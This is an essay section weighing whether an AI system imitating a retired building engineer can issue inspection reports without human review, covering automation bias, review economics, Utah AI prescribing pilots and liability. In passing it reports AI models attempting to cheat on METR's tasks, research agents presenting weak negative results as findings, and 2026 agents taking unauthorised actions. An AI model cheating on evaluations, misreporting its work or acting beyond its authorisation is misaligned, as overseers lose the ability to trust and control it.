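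METR's August 2025 time horizons for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform*. A firm needs a success rate much higher than 80% to let work go out unchecked. METR fits a smooth curve to the successes and failures, and extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 30 seconds. This extrapolation goes well beyond what the data can support, but it suggests that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to what work can go out unchecked.

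Newer models can do far longer tasks. By May 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If the model's success curve had the same shape as GPT-5's, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would mean about three hours at 80% and three and a half minutes at 99%. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When it last expanded them, it acknowledged that the newest models fail relatively few (METR, 2026). The result for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat.

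All these tasks involve software, and most have a clear criterion for success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that real work is messier. According to his analysis of OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI, the length of task that AI completes successfully 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating from METR's chart would predict. Building inspection is more like this messier work than like a self-contained programming task.

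If the firm wants the imitator to follow buildings over time, it therefore has to test the imitator on whole files, from first inspection to last. The engineer's 900 reports may cover only 200 buildings. Even if the firm tested it on all 200 files and found no serious error, up to 1.5% of files could still go wrong.

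## Should expert work be delegated to such a system without review?

Suppose the imitator passes its test, and the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than one report in a hundred contains a serious error. The firm still has to decide whether that is good enough to stop reviewing the reports. At 50 reports a week and $100 of an engineer's time for each, reviewing them all costs $260,000 a year.

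### The case for letting reports go out unread

The firm built the imitator to save an expert's time, but proper review uses up much of the time saved, because the reviewer has to study the photographs and form her own view of each defect.

Review may also add less than people expect. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI systems did alone and together. People did better with AI than without it, but the pairs did worse, on average, than the better of the person and the AI working alone. The table gives the difference in standard deviations, where a negative figure means the pair did worse.

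| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text or images | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision, as a reviewer does. In one experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, but together they reached only 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI scored 73%, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it had chosen its answer, made no significant difference.

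This evidence suggests that the successor's review will help while the successor is a better judge than the imitator, and could start to do harm once the imitator is better. However, the experiments predate current models. They also mostly measured average performance, which is a poor guide to the rare dangerous mistake that the firm most wants a reviewer to catch.

Reviewers also tend to accept a machine's answer too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. In the 2025 preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, along with ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who saw only error-free recommendations.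 All 44 doctors had taken 20 hours of training that covered how to judge a language model's output.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

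Consistency is another argument for delegating without review. Goldberg's models beat the clinicians they imitated mainly because the models were more consistent, and a tired reviewer reintroduces some of the inconsistency they removed.

Finally, many people who would use an imitator could never reach the expert. The executive coach Alisa Cohn used to send people who couldn't afford her fee to her podcast and book, and now also sends them to her AI double, according to The Straits Times. The retail analyst Greg Buzek, who sells research to large companies, charges individuals $30 a month to consult his AI double. If either had to read every answer before it went out, the service would cost far more or close. The shortage of experts is more serious in medicine. An executive of the hospital group Intermountain Health, quoted in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare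 processes* (2026), expects up to 40% of the people who provide care today to retire by 2035.

If these users don't get an unreviewed answer, they often get none, so a system somewhat worse than the expert it imitates could still leave them better off. This argument is weak for the engineer's firm, because its clients already get reports that a person has read.

### The case against

A single wrong report can do enough harm to outweigh the time saved by skipping years of review. If the imitator tells an owner that a dangerous balcony is safe and the balcony falls, the hours saved on other reports don't compensate the people underneath. One reply is that expert review doesn't prevent every such accident either, and that the firm can delegate selectively, so that a person still reads anything about balconies. This reply is good for dangers the firm can recognise in advance, but weaker for the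 beam in the car park, which the inspector's draft presented as routine.

A second objection is that one system repeats the same error everywhere. A dozen engineers misjudge different buildings for different reasons, but if an imitator wrongly dismisses rust-stained cracks near columns, it does so in every car park it reviews. Even if the average number of errors is the same, one cold winter with heavy salting would put all the car parks the imitator misjudged under stress at once, including those of any other firms that had licensed it. However, a shared error is easier to fix once someone finds it. The firm can correct the imitator in an afternoon and search its files for every affected report, which nobody could do with a dozen engineers' separate mistakes. But someone is less likely to find the error if nobody reads the reports.

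Using the expert's name causes a different problem. The engineer may have agreed to let the firm use her record, but she has never seen the imitator's advice about this particular beam. A client who reads "prepared using the methods of our former chief engineer" may give the advice the weight of the engineer's forty years' experience. A clear label is the obvious remedy, but it would tell the client only that a machine wrote the advice, not how far to discount it, and neither the firm nor the engineer could say how far. The AI double in Shandong has such a label. ECNS reports that it opens by announcing that it is the digital avatar of a former employee. Some people do treat a double as less than the person. When Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 Harvard students a year, offered them meetings with his double, they wanted to meet him instead.

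The engineer's successors may also lose the skill they need to notice mistakes. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop. A junior engineer who starts work after the imitator arrives would be worse off, because she would never have learned the skill.

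The firm can reduce this risk by having the successor review some drafts without seeing the imitator's reviews. Reading finished reviews would be worse practice, because the imitator has already selected which defects to mention. Her independent reviews also give the firm an opinion that automation bias can't have affected. They take time, so a firm that adopts the imitator to cut its staff will be tempted to drop them.

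### When review pays for itself

The firm can compare the expected benefit of reviewing a report with its cost. Review pays when

error probability × share of errors caught × loss from an error > cost of review

Suppose 1% of reports contain a serious error, each uncaught error costs $20,000, and reviewing a report costs $100. A reviewer who catches 60% of these errors saves an average of 0.01 × 0.6 × $20,000 = $120 per report, so the review is worth paying for. If the reviewer catches only 40%, the review saves $80, which is less than it costs, and it breaks even at 50%.

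The share of errors the reviewer catches therefore matters as much as the error rate, and the firm can measure it by planting errors. A low share could be a reason to stop reviewing or to review better. If the successor wrote down her own decision before seeing the imitator's, and this raised her share to 80%, reviewing a report would be worth $160, although it would probably take longer. Reading more carefully would not help with the hairline-crack drafts, which leave out what made ten of them urgent.

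The formula also assumes that reviewers never make a report worse. If the successor turns one sound report in 500 into a wrong one, and each wrong report causes the same loss as before, these new errors cost about $40 per report reviewed (0.99 × 0.002 × $20,000). The net benefit of a reviewer who catches 60% of errors then falls from $120 to $80, which no longer covers the cost of review.

An average error rate can also be misleading. Imagine that the imitator makes serious errors in 0.25% of routine reports, which are four-fifths of the total, and in 4% of the difficult remainder. The overall rate is still 1%, but review is worth only $30 for a routine report and $480 for a difficult one. By reviewing only the difficult reports, the firm would cut its annual review bill from $260,000 to $52,000 and still cover the reports containing four-fifths of the serious errors.

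### What the formula leaves out

An average loss of $20,000 could mean that every error costs about that much, or that 99 errors in 100 cost $5,000 and the other causes a death and a $1.5 million loss. The formula gives the same answer in both cases. With a 1% error rate, the fatal error would occur about once in 10,000 reports, or roughly every four years at this firm. The firm can absorb the small losses, but it can't undo a death, and one large claim might put it out of business.

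How long an error stays correctable also matters. If the next inspection would catch a mistake before it did any damage, the loss is small. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from state rules, follows a similar principle. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office is less willing to allow a test when a wrong answer would do more harm or when the harm would be harder to undo.

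A firm that weighs the cost of review only against the claims it expects to pay will review too little, because it leaves out losses to the owner and the tenants, who live under the balcony.

The error rate is itself uncertain, so the firm should value review using the average of the possible rates, weighted by their probabilities, rather than the most likely rate. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 90% chance that the imitator errs in 0.2% of reports and a 10% chance that it has an unnoticed flaw and errs in 10% of them. At the most likely rate, review is worth only $24 a report. The weighted average is 1.18%, and at that rate review is worth about $142, mostly because of the possible flaw.

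Reviewing 200 reports would also show which figure is right. It would take four weeks and cost $20,000. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would find about 12 if the imitator has the flaw and probably none if it doesn't. The formula leaves out this benefit because it counts only each review's value for the report being reviewed. When the firm stops reviewing, it also loses the corrections that improve the imitator and any way to notice that a new building code has made last year's error rate obsolete.

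### Checking a sample after release

The firm could keep part of this information by having someone read a random tenth of the reports after they go out, which would cost about $26,000 a year. If the reader checked 260 reports in a year and found no serious errors, the firm could conclude that the serious error rate is below about 1.2%, or about 1.9% if the reader catches only 60% of errors. This is about as informative as the original test, and it covers the imitator's current work.

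The sample has to be random. If the firm reads only the reports with low confidence scores, it will miss the mistakes the system made with high confidence. The firm can't rely on complaints instead, because owners seldom complain that a report was too reassuring. It can read extra reports from the riskiest buildings, as long as every report has some chance of being selected and the firm corrects for the unequal chances when it calculates the overall error rate.

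Sampling finds errors slowly, however. Suppose the building code changes and the imitator's error rate jumps to 5%. With full review, the reader would catch one or two errors in the first week. With a sample of five reports a week, the reader would take nearly seven weeks on average to find the first error, and about 17 wrong reports would have gone out by then. The firm could still withdraw them if the owners hadn't already acted, or failed to act, because of them. Sampling after release therefore suits work where mistakes cause damage slowly.

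### Where institutions have already allowed it

Regulators have begun to let some systems do expert work that takes effect without prior review. None of these systems imitates a single expert, so these cases are evidence about how to manage the release of unreviewed work, but not about how well an expert's recorded work can support it.

The clearest case is IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can blind people with diabetes, and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the images. In *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (2018), Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. The system identified 87.2% of the patients who had more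 than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not.

So the device missed about one sick patient in eight. That rate is tolerable here partly because the device is used for only one question about one kind of image, and the trial compared its results with those of a specialist reading centre. The device refers patients with a positive result to an eye specialist and tells the others to come back in twelve months. Because the disease usually develops slowly, the next test gives most missed patients another chance to be diagnosed. The same miss rate would be alarming for dangerous beams. The engineer also tells owners to wait twelve months, but a corroded beam may fail sooner.

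Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals has had more publicity, but the available reports don't yet show any renewal being issued without review. Doctronic's chatbot checks a patient's existing prescription, asks about side effects and changes in health, and recommends whether to renew. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. A doctor has to approve every renewal during the first phase, although the press described the system as working without doctors when it launched in January 2026. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that doctors still had to approve every renewal. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company said in July it expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

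In the second phase, the chatbot may send renewals straight to the pharmacist, who can refer any of them to a doctor. Originally, this phase could begin once 250 prescriptions had gone through in total. The state now requires 250 in each group of medicines, as well as approval from its AI office. It has also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat but can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms.

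TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results of the first five months. Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system passed the remaining 28% to a doctor, and the doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these. Out of 1,000 requests, about 65 would have gone to a pharmacy without the information the doctor wanted, and about 87 patients would have waited for a doctor unnecessarily.

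It is unclear how many of the 65 disagreements were mistakes. In slides on the early data, the State of Utah reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with one another, so some of the disagreement is ordinary variation between doctors. The 91% agreement rate, on which the planned release depends, may also be too high. If the doctors saw the system's recommendation before they decided, automation bias would have raised the rate. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

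According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident about three months into the trial, but the office had no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. The state's medical licensing board learned about the trial only after it had begun, and in April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter of protest. The board argued that renewing a prescription is itself a clinical decision, because someone has to reassess the dose, the side effects and any new interactions. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) and did not suspend the trial.

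HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a newer Utah trial that moves in stages from full review to sampling. Nolla Health's app examines photographs of a patient's face and prescribes creams and gels for acne. For the first 100 patients, a doctor reviews each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them weekly. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

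To advance, the app must agree with the reviewing doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a condition that should rule out the drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The state was right to set a separate limit for dangerous errors, but the first stage, with 100 patients, is too short to detect them reliably. If one patient in 20 has such a condition, the first stage will include about five. An app that missed a fifth of these conditions would still have about a 33% chance of catching all five. Its chance of catching every one among the next 400 patients would be only about 1%, but by the time doctors found the errors, the prescriptions would already have gone out. This is a reasonable risk with acne cream, whose most likely side effects are redness and peeling. The engineer's firm couldn't use the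 same schedule for balconies, because an error found too late could kill someone.

Agents have done much worse on open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

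The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They also gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half the budget unspent. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, two papers are a small sample, and newer models might do better. The result is still relevant to an imitator, because the firm needs its chief engineer to judge whether a result is good enough, and an agent can lack that judgement even when it carries out every step competently.

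Kirgis and colleagues also had the agents submit their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults the researchers later found and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. If the researchers had released only work that the AI reviewers accepted, they would have released neither paper. A second model may therefore be useful for preventing the release of work that it can't make good.

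Courts have punished lawyers who filed AI-generated text without checking it. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, decided in September 2025, a California appeal court fined the lawyer Amir Mostafavi $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were invented. He had written the brief, asked ChatGPT to improve it, and filed the result without reading it again.

All these failures concern the quality of the work. In 2026, AI agents at several companies also took actions that nobody had authorised, so the firm should treat what its imitator is permitted to do as a separate decision from how good its answers are.

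### Who answers for an error

If an unread report leads to an injury, the law gives the owner or tenant some recourse, even if the expert never saw the report, the firm relied on the software and the supplier's contract disclaims responsibility. The rules vary by country, and few courts have dealt with systems of this kind.

The retired engineer is the least likely of the three to be liable. She neither wrote nor approved the report, and agreeing to the use of her record is different from giving advice about a building. Her position changes if she lets the firm put her signature on the imitator's work. The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers forbids engineers to sign documents not prepared under their direction and control, and state licensing rules contain similar requirements. The same rules apply to her successor. They may rule out unreviewed delegation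 of any report that needs an engineer's seal, regardless of the cost calculation.

The firm might argue that an engineer who sets the imitator's rules and thresholds directs and controls its reports. Utah's AI office accepts a similar argument for prescription renewals, which a doctor may approve "through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". An engineering board might not accept it for a beam that no engineer has considered.

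The firm is the most obvious target, since it sold the report. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$800 after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. This was a small claim, and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but an engineering firm seems very unlikely to succeed with the same argument.

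A supplier's liability depends more on where the injury happens and the kind of loss. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. For products put on the market after 9 December 2026, an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the maker was careless. The directive covers death, injury and some damage to property, but not purely financial losses, such as the cost of an unnecessary repair.

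Some suppliers take on the risk themselves. American Medical Association policy is that developers of autonomous medical AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. Doctronic has malpractice cover that holds its system to the standard of a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Insurers have reason to ask about error rates before setting a premium, which gives suppliers some incentive to measure them.

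Doctronic's contract shows that responsibility can be unclear even when someone has tried to assign it. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system, and leaves patients free to sue. Each renewal carries a licensed doctor's name. The state says on its website that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". That may be true of the standards themselves, but the state has promised in the agreement not to enforce certain licensing rules against a doctor whose only part in the renewal is to be the named prescriber.

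Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, has criticised the contract as unclear about Doctronic's accountability when an error injures a patient, and the state has since had the terms revised. She also warns that a supplier may change a system substantially after its approval without the same scrutiny. The engineer's firm would be similarly tempted to skip a new review each time it moved the imitator to a newer base model.

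Before the firm releases any report that no person has read, it should therefore check that its insurance covers such reports, make a named engineer responsible for the imitator's work, and give that engineer the authority to stop releases. If the engineer lacked that authority, clients would have someone to blame for a bad report, but later reports would be no safer.
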